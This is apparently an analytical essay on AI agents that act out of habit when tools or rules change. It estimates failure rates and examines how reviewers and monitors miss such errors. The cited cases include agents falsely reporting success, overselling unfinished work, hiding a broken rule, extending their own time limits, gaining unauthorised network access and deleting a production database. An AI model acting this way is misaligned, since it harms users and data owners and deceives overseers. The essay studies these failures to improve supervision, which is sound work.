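The best way to make a test case look ordinary is to use a real deviation, such as a software update, a closed account or an outdated manual. Real deviations come with surrounding detail that an invented world lacks. For example, the tester can take a service that renamed a field, restore the versions from before and after the update, and send the same request to both. This gives a matched pair without any strange rules. A single conflict case in a long session of normal work will also look less like a test than fifty in a row.

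A natural deviation is not enough if everything around it still looks like a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. This deviation was unplanned, but the models really were in an evaluation and had been told so, which gave them a reason to explain away signs that the systems were real.

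Natural deviations are also harder to control, since a real update often changes several things at once. A practical compromise is to measure the habit precisely with planted changes, then run a smaller set of tests with real ones. If the agent takes the habitual action at a similar rate in both, suspicion of a test probably had little effect on the results.

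## Estimating how often it happens in real use

A failure rate measured on conflict cases overestimates the failure rate in real use, because the agent's default is usually right in ordinary work. To predict how many of next month's tasks will fail, an operator (the person or company running the agent) also needs to know how often real tasks deviate from the typical situation and how often something stops the mistake.

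### Three factors

The share of tasks that fail in this way is

*d* × *h* × *u*

where *d* is the share of tasks with a relevant deviation, *h* is the share of those tasks in which the agent takes the habitual action, and *u* is the share of those actions that nobody and nothing corrects.

Suppose that 1% of tasks involve a silent interface change. When Xu and colleagues gave agents out-of-date experience and complete documentation, 54% of the runs failed. That figure already combines *h* and *u*, because runs in which the agent repaired its own mistake don't count as failures. The estimate is therefore 0.01 × 0.54 = 0.0054, or about 5 failures in 1,000 tasks. An agent that does 200 tasks a day would fail this way about once a day.

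The 54% also splits into two factors, *u* and *h*. Of the 281 runs that started with the old call, 186 failed, so *u* was about 66% and *h* must have been about 81%. The table changes one factor at a time.

| Scenario | Tasks with a silent change (*d*) | Old call (*h*) | Not corrected (*u*) | Failures per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% (assumed) | 81% (measured) | 66% (measured) | 5 |
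| Changes are rarer | 0.1% (assumed) | 81% (measured) | 66% (measured) | 0.5 |
| Changes are more common | 5% (assumed) | 81% (measured) | 66% (measured) | 27 |
| The habit is weaker | 1% (assumed) | 40% (assumed) | 66% (measured) | 3 |
| The agent checks its results more often | 1% (assumed) | 81% (measured) | 10% (assumed) | 0.8 |

The result is only as reliable as its weakest factor, the 1%. There is no good published estimate of how often an agent's tasks involve a silent change, so the 5 in 1,000 illustrates the method and isn't a forecast. The measured factors may also be quite different for a stronger model or a real service.

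The 54% also applies only to agents that used the tool before the change and still have that experience in the conversation. An operator who uses this figure should therefore exclude from *d* any task that the agent starts without that history.

An average also doesn't show how the failures cluster. At 200 tasks a day, 1% of the tasks over 100 days is 200, or one day's worth, and these could all occur on the day after a calendar service renames a field. About 108 would fail that day, and none on the other 99 days. An operator who checked a typical day would find nothing wrong.

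### When a wrong call raises no error

A renamed field does less harm if the service rejects the old name, because the agent then has a chance to correct itself. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how commercial services respond to wrong calls. In one people-search service, a search for the seniority level `vp` at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people. With `vice_president` instead of `vp`, it found none. With the size range written as `51-200` instead of `51,200`, it found 160,884, the same number as with no size limit, because the service ignored the filter without returning an error.

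The researchers tested mistakes of this kind on services from 27 vendors. When the interface's published definition stated the allowed values or format in a form a program can check, all 111 wrong calls raised an error. When only a sentence in the description stated them, 44 of 61 failed silently. Both counts exclude calls that the service understood despite the mistake.

All the calls went through Monid, a company that gives customers access to many services through one interface, and its software raised 110 of the 111 errors before the call reached the vendor. A vendor without such a check might have accepted some of the same calls. The researchers are affiliated with the organisation that runs Monid, and they tested only cheap calls that read data. On the other hand, they excluded 42 parameters that had no visible effect on the results, and a service may have been silently ignoring some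 of those.

They also examined 2,501 public interface descriptions, and 40.1% contained at least one constraint stated only in prose. This figure makes the problem look more common than it is for any single call, because the average description has 288 parameters and at most 2.4% of all parameters had such a constraint. Neither percentage is an estimate of *d*, since agents use some parameters far more than others and a constraint in prose may match what the agent would do anyway. The closest result to a renamed field comes from a small test in which Li and colleagues sent a nonexistent parameter to five services, and four ignored it.

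Twelve models then used three of these parameters in tasks written in everyday language. One parameter's description gave only one of the 18 accepted department names as an example, and in all 88 attempts the models chose a name that the service didn't accept. This doesn't count as acting out of habit, since the agents had no document that listed the accepted names. Where the description listed the accepted values, 9 of 178 attempts (5%) failed silently. That is far below the 81% in the experiment with out-of-date experience, perhaps because these models had no successful earlier call to copy.

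Few agents recovered from an empty result. In the 94 runs that ended with one, the agent had tried another value in only 11, and none of these attempts found the data. The agent told the user there were no matches in 41% of the 94 runs and made up a figure in 12%.

### Failures reported as successes

If an agent's final message says that a task failed, the user can still step in. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In 616 runs, or 6%, the agent failed but reported success. These runs made up 36% of all failures, including 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks.

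In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check whether the problem was fixed, which may have prevented false reports. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom was the only one of the three domains where the customer could check.

Advani also analysed runs in AppWorld's simulated apps, where older agents falsely reported success in 75.8% of failures. That figure covers two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure and excludes 3,120 runs that stopped without any report.

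These failures had many causes, and some were easy for the agent to detect, such as an airline agent's lack of permission to give a refund. After a silent change, the agent has no such sign of trouble unless it checks, so Advani's percentages are probably too low for failures caused by silent changes. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, nearly all such failures ended in a false success report when the documentation was complete.

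Agents may also report success after an error they did see. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) describes agents that changed the user's request after an error so that they could say they had completed it.

### Evidence from realistic work

Some tests resemble office work more closely than renaming a single field does. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 65 routine tasks at fictional companies, each governed by a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Every task had its own version of the handbook, with changes to rules such as who may approve a dismissal or how long a lab result stays valid. The best of 30 configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest effort setting, met every requirement in 36.2% of runs.

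The 63.8% failure rate doesn't measure how often agents act out of habit. Each task had 12.7 requirements on average, and an agent that met each one independently 92% of the time would pass only about 35% of runs. The researchers also chose tasks in which the handbook determines the right action, so the benchmark isn't a representative sample of ordinary office work.

Reading failed runs revealed four recurring patterns. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether habit could be the cause.

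| Pattern | Example | Could it be habit? |
|---|---|---|
| A request overrides the rule | A vice president orders a dismissal that only two other people may authorise, and GPT-5.5 carries it out | Possibly, since employees usually act on a senior manager's order, but the agent may just favour the most recent request |
| The agent checks and then ignores the result | Claude Opus 4.8 looks up who approved a $7,500 item, then mistakes the junior analyst for the finance controller | Probably not, because the agent confused facts it had already found |
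| The agent skips the check | Gemini 3.5 Flash submits a case without opening the lab result, which is one day too old | Possibly, since documents in a case file are usually valid, but the agent may have been saving effort |
| The final report claims compliance | The same agent reports that it strictly followed the procedure | No, because the report comes after the mistake |

Panavas and colleagues don't count how often each pattern occurred, and they didn't run the tasks with unaltered handbooks, so *h* can't be calculated from their results. A tester could measure it for the lab case by running the same file under a six-month limit and a twelve-month limit. If the agent submits the case both times without opening the result, the rule has no influence on the agent's behavior.

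In *AutoBuddy* (2026), agents look for work to do in a simulated workplace. They brought up 2,304 items that were already closed and treated 43% of them as still open. Requests in an inbox usually need action, so the agents may have assumed that these did too, or they may have missed the messages that closed them. The percentage also leaves out any closed items that the agents rightly never brought up.

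An agent can have a strong habit and still do the task correctly. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a data task that Llama 4 Maverick, now an old model, completed in 22 of 30 runs. In 21 of those 22, it first assumed a wrong column name, such as `age` instead of `AGE_YRS`. Its code handled the missing column without crashing and produced results such as an average age of 0.0. These impossible results led the model to check the column names and correct the code. So *h* was at least 70%, but the agent corrected the mistake in all 21 of those runs. It might have missed a mistake that gave a believable average.

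#### A tool that returned no number

*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* (Wainstock, 2026) describes a failure in an official Google tutorial that nobody had designed as a test. The tutorial's currency-conversion agent must send all calculations to a second agent and never do arithmetic itself. Sometimes the second agent replied that it had finished but gave no result. In 16 of 20 such runs, Gemini 3 presented a final amount anyway. It never told the user that anything had gone wrong.

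The 80% is again a rate among conflict cases, because Wainstock counted only runs in which the second agent had returned no final number. The post doesn't report how often that happens, so it gives no value for *d*. The amounts were usually correct, so an operator who checked only the answers would usually have found no problem.

Habit is one possible cause, since a calculation tool normally returns a number and the agent normally presents it. Wainstock argues instead that the model knowingly broke the rule and hid this, because some reasoning traces mention both the rule and the missing number. Unclear instructions also contributed. The agent was supposed to stop if a tool's status was "error", but this reply had no status. When Wainstock told the agent to stop if any tool failed, the violations disappeared in one of two test setups and became much rarer in the other. The runs can't distinguish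 habit from an attempt to give the user an answer, because both lead to the same action.

### Damage to live systems

In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a problem with its credentials and deleted a storage volume with a single call. The volume held both the live data and the backups. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The hosting company's interface did not require confirmation, and the agent had an access token that worked outside staging.

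This looks like a clear example of acting on the usual setup, in which deleting something in staging leaves the live system alone, but the evidence that the agent assumed this is its own later account. *AI agent goes rogue*, from robotcentral, quotes the agent's reply when Crane asked for an explanation. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't verified this. A model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it matches what led to the deletion. The news item *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* also advises caution about details that come from the chatbot.

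The deletion is better established, although the public details come mainly from Crane. Reports differ on the lasting damage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage, while the news item reports that the company eventually recovered the data. To show that the agent acted out of habit, an investigator would need the log from before the call, to see whether the agent could have found out what the volume contained. The investigator could then repeat the task in a copy of the system where the volume really did hold only test data.

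*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a similar case from July, in which Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. The headline quotes the agent's admission of fault, which is no better evidence of the cause than the admission in the PocketOS case.

Reported cases can't be turned into a rate. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, a company that sells security software, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed in the same period, or how many of the 188 cases involved an agent acting on the typical situation instead of the actual one. The collection is also bound to miss less noticeable failures. People notice a deleted database quickly, but they may never trace a missed meeting back to an agent.

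One record of real use, *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026), does give the total number of sessions. One developer built a large program with coding agents over 283 sessions. The agents worked from project notes that they had mostly written themselves, and at least twice, outdated notes led them to write code for an earlier version of the program. That is 0.7% of sessions, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.5%. The developer caught both known errors in testing, each in the session where it occurred. The count is a minimum from a single project, and a session can contain many tasks.

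### Measuring the rate from an operator's own logs

An operator can estimate all three factors for its own agents, starting with the changes. Comparing successive dated copies of every tool definition will reveal renamed fields, but not numbers whose meaning has changed. To find those, the operator can send the same harmless calls to a test account every day and read back the results. If a task with priority 1 was stored as "highest" on Monday and "lowest" on Tuesday, the scale has changed. Agents' notes can also go out of date, and Vasilopoulos wrote a program that warns when the code has changed but the notes about it haven't.

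Li and colleagues' method can show in advance which mistakes would go unnoticed. It compares a call without the parameter, a call with a valid value and a call with a wrong value. If the wrong value gives the same result as leaving the parameter out, but the valid value gives a different one, the service is ignoring the wrong value. The whole study cost less than $8.

Once the operator has a list of changes, they can use the logs to calculate *d* for the known changes, which is the share of tasks that used a changed tool. When sampling logs to read, it is better to take many from just after known changes and fewer from other periods than to sample purely at random. At 5 failures per 1,000 tasks, 200 random logs would contain no failures about 37% of the time. The operator can then estimate the overall failure rate by weighting the rates from the two groups by each group's share of all tasks.

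For example, suppose 2% of tasks use a tool that changed within the past week. The operator reads logs from 100 of these tasks and finds 20 habitual failures, then reads logs from 300 other tasks and finds none. The estimate is 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0, or 0.4% of all tasks. But finding no failures in *n* logs only rules out rates above roughly 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), which here is 1%. Failures that don't involve a recently changed tool could therefore occur in almost 1% of all tasks, more than twice the estimate.

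A program should compare each request with the stored result, because reading the agent's final messages won't reveal these failures. Panavas and colleagues also checked for unwanted side effects. In one task, the agent had to add three interviews to a calendar with 283 events, and the program checked that the calendar ended up with exactly 286.

When a program can't easily check the result, the operator has to choose which logs a person should read. Advani found that language models were poor at this. When each method could flag 10% of the customer-service runs, the best judge model found 13% of the false success reports, while a simple classifier based on word patterns found 72%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it needed new labelled examples to work well on another kind of task. The failure rate among flagged logs is not a valid estimate of the rate for all tasks.

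These checks find failures from any cause. To identify the ones caused by habit, the operator can replay each failed task several times in a matched pair of isolated copies of the service, one with the change and one without. If the agent makes the same call in both copies and fails only in the changed one, habit is a likely cause, provided the controls rule out difficulty, ambiguity and distrust.

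The operator can also take ordinary tasks that went well and replay them with one condition changed. This measures *h* on the kind of work the agent really does, if the replay keeps the agent's own history. It is less reliable for *u*, because no colleague is there to notice that an invitation never arrived. Logs can help estimate *u* if they show how often users came back to correct the agent's work, but they won't include corrections that people made without telling the agent.

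## What the failure means for supervising agents

People and programs that supervise agents mostly look for actions that seem wrong. A habitual action seems right because it would be right in almost any other situation, so it can pass several checks without anyone being careless.

### How a wrong action gets past supervision

In the calendar service, `start_time` sets when invitations go out. Suppose the documented field for the start of the meeting is `begins_at`. A user asks an agent to book a security review for 14:00 on Friday, and a colleague has to approve every booking.

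1. The agent reads the documentation but still writes 14:00 on Friday under `start_time`.
2. The colleague sees a call that creates an event named "Security review" with a start time of 14:00 on Friday. This matches the request, so the colleague approves it.
3. The service accepts the call, since `start_time` is a valid field, and gives the meeting its standard start of 09:00.
4. A second AI model reviews the log, finds that the title, day and time match the request, and raises no objection.
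5. The agent reports that it has booked the review for Friday at 14:00, which is what the user expected to hear.

The invitations go out five hours after the meeting's stored start time. The detail that makes the call wrong appears only in the documentation, not in the request, the call, the confirmation or the final message, so nothing prompts the colleague, the reviewer or the user to look it up.

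An agent's own report of its work can make supervision harder. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that listed everything they had done but played down or omitted what they had skipped. Their write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that unfinished work was complete. When Greenblatt asked an agent directly whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted immediately that it hadn't. Asking takes little effort, but it is less likely to expose a habitual action, because the agent may have no sign that the action is wrong. Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from his own difficult projects with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are now old models.

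An unnoticed mistake can also spread to later work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models chains of 20 programming requests. Each request started a new conversation but built on the code from the previous one. Hidden tests checked the work, and the agent never saw the results. On average, the final code passed every test in 51% of the chains, but only 39% of the chains had no mistake at any point. An error rate of 5% per request would leave about the same share of chains free of mistakes (0.95²⁰ is 36%).

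In one study, after a single unnoticed mistake, the next request failed nearly three times as often. This was partly because the requests that followed a mistake were harder, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from correct code. The study covered many kinds of mistakes and didn't separately examine those caused by habit. A wrong booking could lead to further mistakes in the same way, for example if another agent reserves a room for the wrong time stored in the calendar.

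### Why local safety rules are exposed

A rule against emailing customers' passwords forbids something that is wrong nearly everywhere, so an agent's habits usually agree with it. But a hospital might have a local rule that forbids staff to restart a certain server before calling the ward, because patient monitors depend on it. Restarting a frozen server is usually fine, which is why the hospital needs the rule. Whenever an agent would normally restart that server, it faces a conflict case.

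Agents don't seem to take more care when an action has consequences. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 matched pairs of tasks. Each pair has one task where the agent should act and one where it should refuse or ask, for instance because two records conflict. The models correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something and 61.8% of the tasks that only involved finding information.

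Testers can also mistake inability for obedience. *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles* (Potham, 2025) reports a small pilot in which six models moved through a grid with and without a special rule. When the rule was never to step on red floor, adherence ranged from 0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 100% for o4-mini. When the rule was never to pick up a blue key, Llama 4 Scout obeyed in 95% of runs and Llama 4 Maverick in 30%, but Scout looked safer largely because it often failed to pick things up at all. In half of the layouts, the agent could finish only by breaking the rule, so the violations reflect both habit and pressure to complete the task.

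### When the reviewer has the same habit

In an invented example, an agent takes 100 wrong actions out of habit. A reviewer that errs independently of the agent misses 20 of them, while a reviewer with the same habit misses 80. A second independent reviewer would miss about 20% of the remaining 20, leaving about 4. If both reviewers share the agent's habit, the second might miss nearly all of the same 80. Testing reviewers on ordinary slips might not reveal this problem, because they could all catch slips equally well.

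Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the models would agree if their errors were independent. A CAPA score of 0 means they agree only as often as expected, and a score of 1 means they always agree. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every answer, but this example uses only the chosen answers. If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, they should both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so expected agreement is about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 85% of the questions, CAPA is 0.197/0.347, or about 0.57.

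Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of that correlation, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate. Across 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and they note that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores.

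*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, because accurate models tended to share errors anyway.

More recent models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the researchers' formula, three such judges are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent ones. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07. However, a reviewer that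 makes different mistakes helps only if it doesn't make too many. A mixed panel of 11 judges was right slightly less often than the three strong ones on this dataset (91.5% against 93.3%), though more often on another (71.3% against 68.0%).

These three studies used exam questions and preferences between texts, so they are indirect evidence about tool-use habits. Cuadron and Gupta ran a closer test, in which each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. The reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The test was hard because every wrong implementation was one an agent had already submitted as finished.

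*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of AI review. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs in one set. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of them, and the model and the people together found 82.1%. Review agents did up to 25.5% worse on the researchers' internal code, possibly because local conventions matter more there.

#### A different model or different evidence

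A reviewer can also miss an error because it sees the same misleading information as the agent. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) separated this cause from flaws the models share. Each action, such as restarting a job or changing access rights, had to pass two checks. The first check used data from the same source as the agent's, and the researchers varied the second. The table shows how many unsafe actions passed both.

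| Second check | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Giving the checking model an independent source helped far more than changing the model. But the faults were mostly outdated records, the checking models were small, and the advantage of an independent source did not appear in a follow-up with financial documents. Still, the calendar reviewer had a similar problem, because it read the agent's log and never opened the stored meeting.

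A reviewer also needs to know what the right result is. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that a reviewer given only the code can compare it only with itself. Someone reviewing an agent's actions needs the original request and the local rules, because the agent's summary may leave out the rule the agent overlooked.

### What reasoning traces offer a monitor

Some operators use a program or another model to monitor the agent's reasoning traces. Whether this helps depends on what the agent wrote before it acted.

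| What the trace contains | Check that can catch the error | Check that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A correct objection to the action | Compare the reasons with the action | Compare only the announced decision with the action |
| The deciding detail, dismissed as a misprint | Ask a person whenever the agent dismisses a local exception | Look only for contradictions in the reasoning |
| No sign of the detail | Compare the call or the stored result with the documentation | Read only the trace |

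A monitor has the most evidence when a trace contains a correct objection, as when the chess models refuted a move and then played it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports a similar failure in poker. The agent's rule was to raise if its chance of winning exceeded the break-even chance by more than five percentage points. In one hand, it put these chances at 42% and 16.7% and repeated the rule, but then chose to call because its hand had "marginal strength". In 33.4% of its errors, one agent stated plausible numbers and the right rule, then announced a decision that didn't follow from them. The announced decision almost always matched the action, so a monitor would have had to check whether the decision followed from the numbers and the rule.

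Reading the trace more closely won't help when the trace never mentions the detail. The agents Engländer and colleagues studied often passed over complete solutions without mentioning them. A monitor that also reads tool results may do better. In the *AgentAbstain* tasks where the reason to stop appeared during the work, agents had already seen it in a tool result in 74% of the failures. But a monitor that also assumes the typical situation may overlook the same line, so it helps to give the monitor a list of local exceptions to look for.

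An agent that acts without reasoning first may also leave no useful trace. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested small models on a rule against moving locked files, in some cases after a message had changed whether a file was locked. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning first, it mostly followed the old status. It moved the file in 17 cases where the message had locked it and in only 4 where the message had unlocked it. When it reasoned first, its action depended strongly on the reasoning, so a monitor can act on that reasoning before the file is moved.

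Supervisors need an agent's trace as well as its final message, because the message can misstate what the agent did. In 2.6% of the *AgentAbstain* runs where the agent should have held back, it acted or delivered the result and then claimed that it hadn't. When the agent had changed something, the log of its tool calls showed that the claim was false.

### Habit or intent

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research organisation Data & Society, describes a case from tests of the AI Scientist, a research agent built by Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the agent edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Programmers often fix a slow job by raising its time limit, so the agent may have acted out of habit. It may also have been deliberately getting around a constraint, and the edit would look the same in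 a log in either case.

The two causes call for different responses. If an agent broke a rule out of habit, the operator can make the rule more prominent, enforce it in software or train the agent on similar exceptions. If the agent considered the rule but broke it to reach a goal, repeating the rule may not help much. The operator should then restrict the agent's access, stop relying on its reports and search earlier logs for other violations.

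To find out which it was, an investigator can restore the agent's context from just before the violation in an isolated copy of the system, then change one thing at a time and run each version repeatedly.

| Rerun | What to expect from habit | What to expect from intent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the rule | The agent acts the same way about as often | The agent still acts this way, but any attempt to hide it disappears |
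| Put the rule right beside the request | Violations mostly stop | Violations continue, or the agent looks for a way around the rule |
| Make the permitted action just as quick and effective | Violations continue | Violations mostly stop |
| Forbid an unusual action that would help with the task | The agent obeys | The agent breaks this rule too |

Suppose the agent extends the time limit in 40 of 50 reruns with nothing changed. If it does so 3 times with the rule beside the request and 38 times when a faster method is readily available, habit is the better explanation. If it does so 37 times with the rule beside the request and 4 times with the faster method available, the agent was probably breaking the rule for the advantage it gained. Engländer and colleagues have already run a test like the second rerun. When they put the overlooked solution in the user's prompt, agents used it and solved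 substantially more tasks, so the agents had been able to use the information all along.

Reruns show what an action depends on, but that isn't always enough to tell habit from intent. Greenblatt suspects that overselling comes from learned tendencies to appear successful and doubts that it is intentional sabotage. An agent with such tendencies might respond to a change in the payoff much as a deliberate rule-breaker would. An agent that suspects it is being tested may also obey during the rerun but not afterwards. The investigator should also confirm that the agent can carry out the permitted action, since otherwise it may have broken the rule only because it had no other method.

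### What supervisors can do and what it costs

**A program can compare the stored result with the request.** In the calendar example, it would find a meeting at 09:00 when the user had asked for 14:00. This works even if the agent and its reviewer share a habit, as long as the program's author doesn't share it too. If the author assumes that `start_time` holds the start of the meeting, the program will approve the wrong booking. Someone has to write and maintain such a check for each type of task.

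Like a read-back, the check comes too late for a payment or an email. For these, the service can test the conditions as it carries out the action. Zheng and colleagues tried this method on a small live database and recorded no unsafe actions in 216 runs when the test covered every condition. When it covered only some, unsafe actions could still get through if an untested condition did not hold.

An agent that fails a check needs to know why, so "The stored meeting starts at 09:00" is a better message than "try again". Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and gave them one chance to repair each mistake. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, but it took 47 to 294 extra model calls per chain, and the share of chains in which agents broke working features rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. For the two models tested, naming the failed tests once helped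 about as much as three rounds of rejection without explanation.

**Approvers should be shown what differs from the usual case.** Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the agent, can see clearly what it is doing and can actually control it. Without these, an approval prompt gives only the appearance of supervision. They add that reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent.

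The calendar prompt could read: "In this service, `start_time` sets when invitations go out. This call does not set the meeting's start time." If 2 of an agent's 200 daily bookings involve such an exception, an approver who has to confirm every booking clicks through 198 ordinary ones. Prompting only for exceptions saves that effort, but someone has to keep the list of exceptions up to date, and any exception missing from it goes through without a prompt. The primer draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory and doesn't measure how many more errors approvers would catch this way. It also makes the organisation responsible for giving approvers time, training and the authority to stop the work. Otherwise, approvers take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

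**Reviewers should differ from the agent.** The results from Zheng and colleagues suggest first giving the reviewer different evidence, such as the stored record, and then adding a different model or a person. This review causes delays. When they tuned their system to allow unsafe actions in at most 5% of tasks, unsafe actions occurred in 1.9%, but the system completed only 38.2% of tasks safely without handing them to a person.

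**Release tests should include conflict cases.** A new version of an agent can get better at its tasks but worse at recognising exceptions. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back. A release test that scores only completed tasks would show the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models' improvement and miss their decline. Matched pairs also catch an agent that has become too hesitant, because it fails the version in which it should act. The pairs take work to build, and testers have to replace them as tools and rules change.

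### How far better models and ordinary safeguards go

Some developers expect most of this supervision to become unnecessary. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents will replace human inspection, but concedes that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family may have the same blind spots. Recent progress gives this view some support. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, completed 39.2% of Cuadron and Gupta's chains, and Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, completed 66.7%. Greenblatt thought the problems described in the April account were about 70% likely to be greatly reduced within a year, but was unsure about overselling in particular and expected similar problems to persist in work that is very hard to check.

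Ordinary software can prevent many failures without an AI reviewer. A narrower access token would have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, and a calendar service that required `begins_at` would have rejected the wrong booking. When a program can check the rule, such safeguards are probably the best protection, because they work whatever the agent or its reviewer assumes.

Software checks work only if someone has turned the rule into code, and many local rules exist only in a handbook or in the memory of the staff. Operators also often can't change a vendor's service. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but if their remaining mistakes are increasingly alike, a second model will catch a smaller share of them. It therefore makes sense to build the most dangerous local exceptions into software first and save human attention for the rules that a program can't check. For example,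 a hospital could have its server refuse to restart until a nurse confirms that the ward has been called, so that neither the agent nor its reviewer has to remember the rule.
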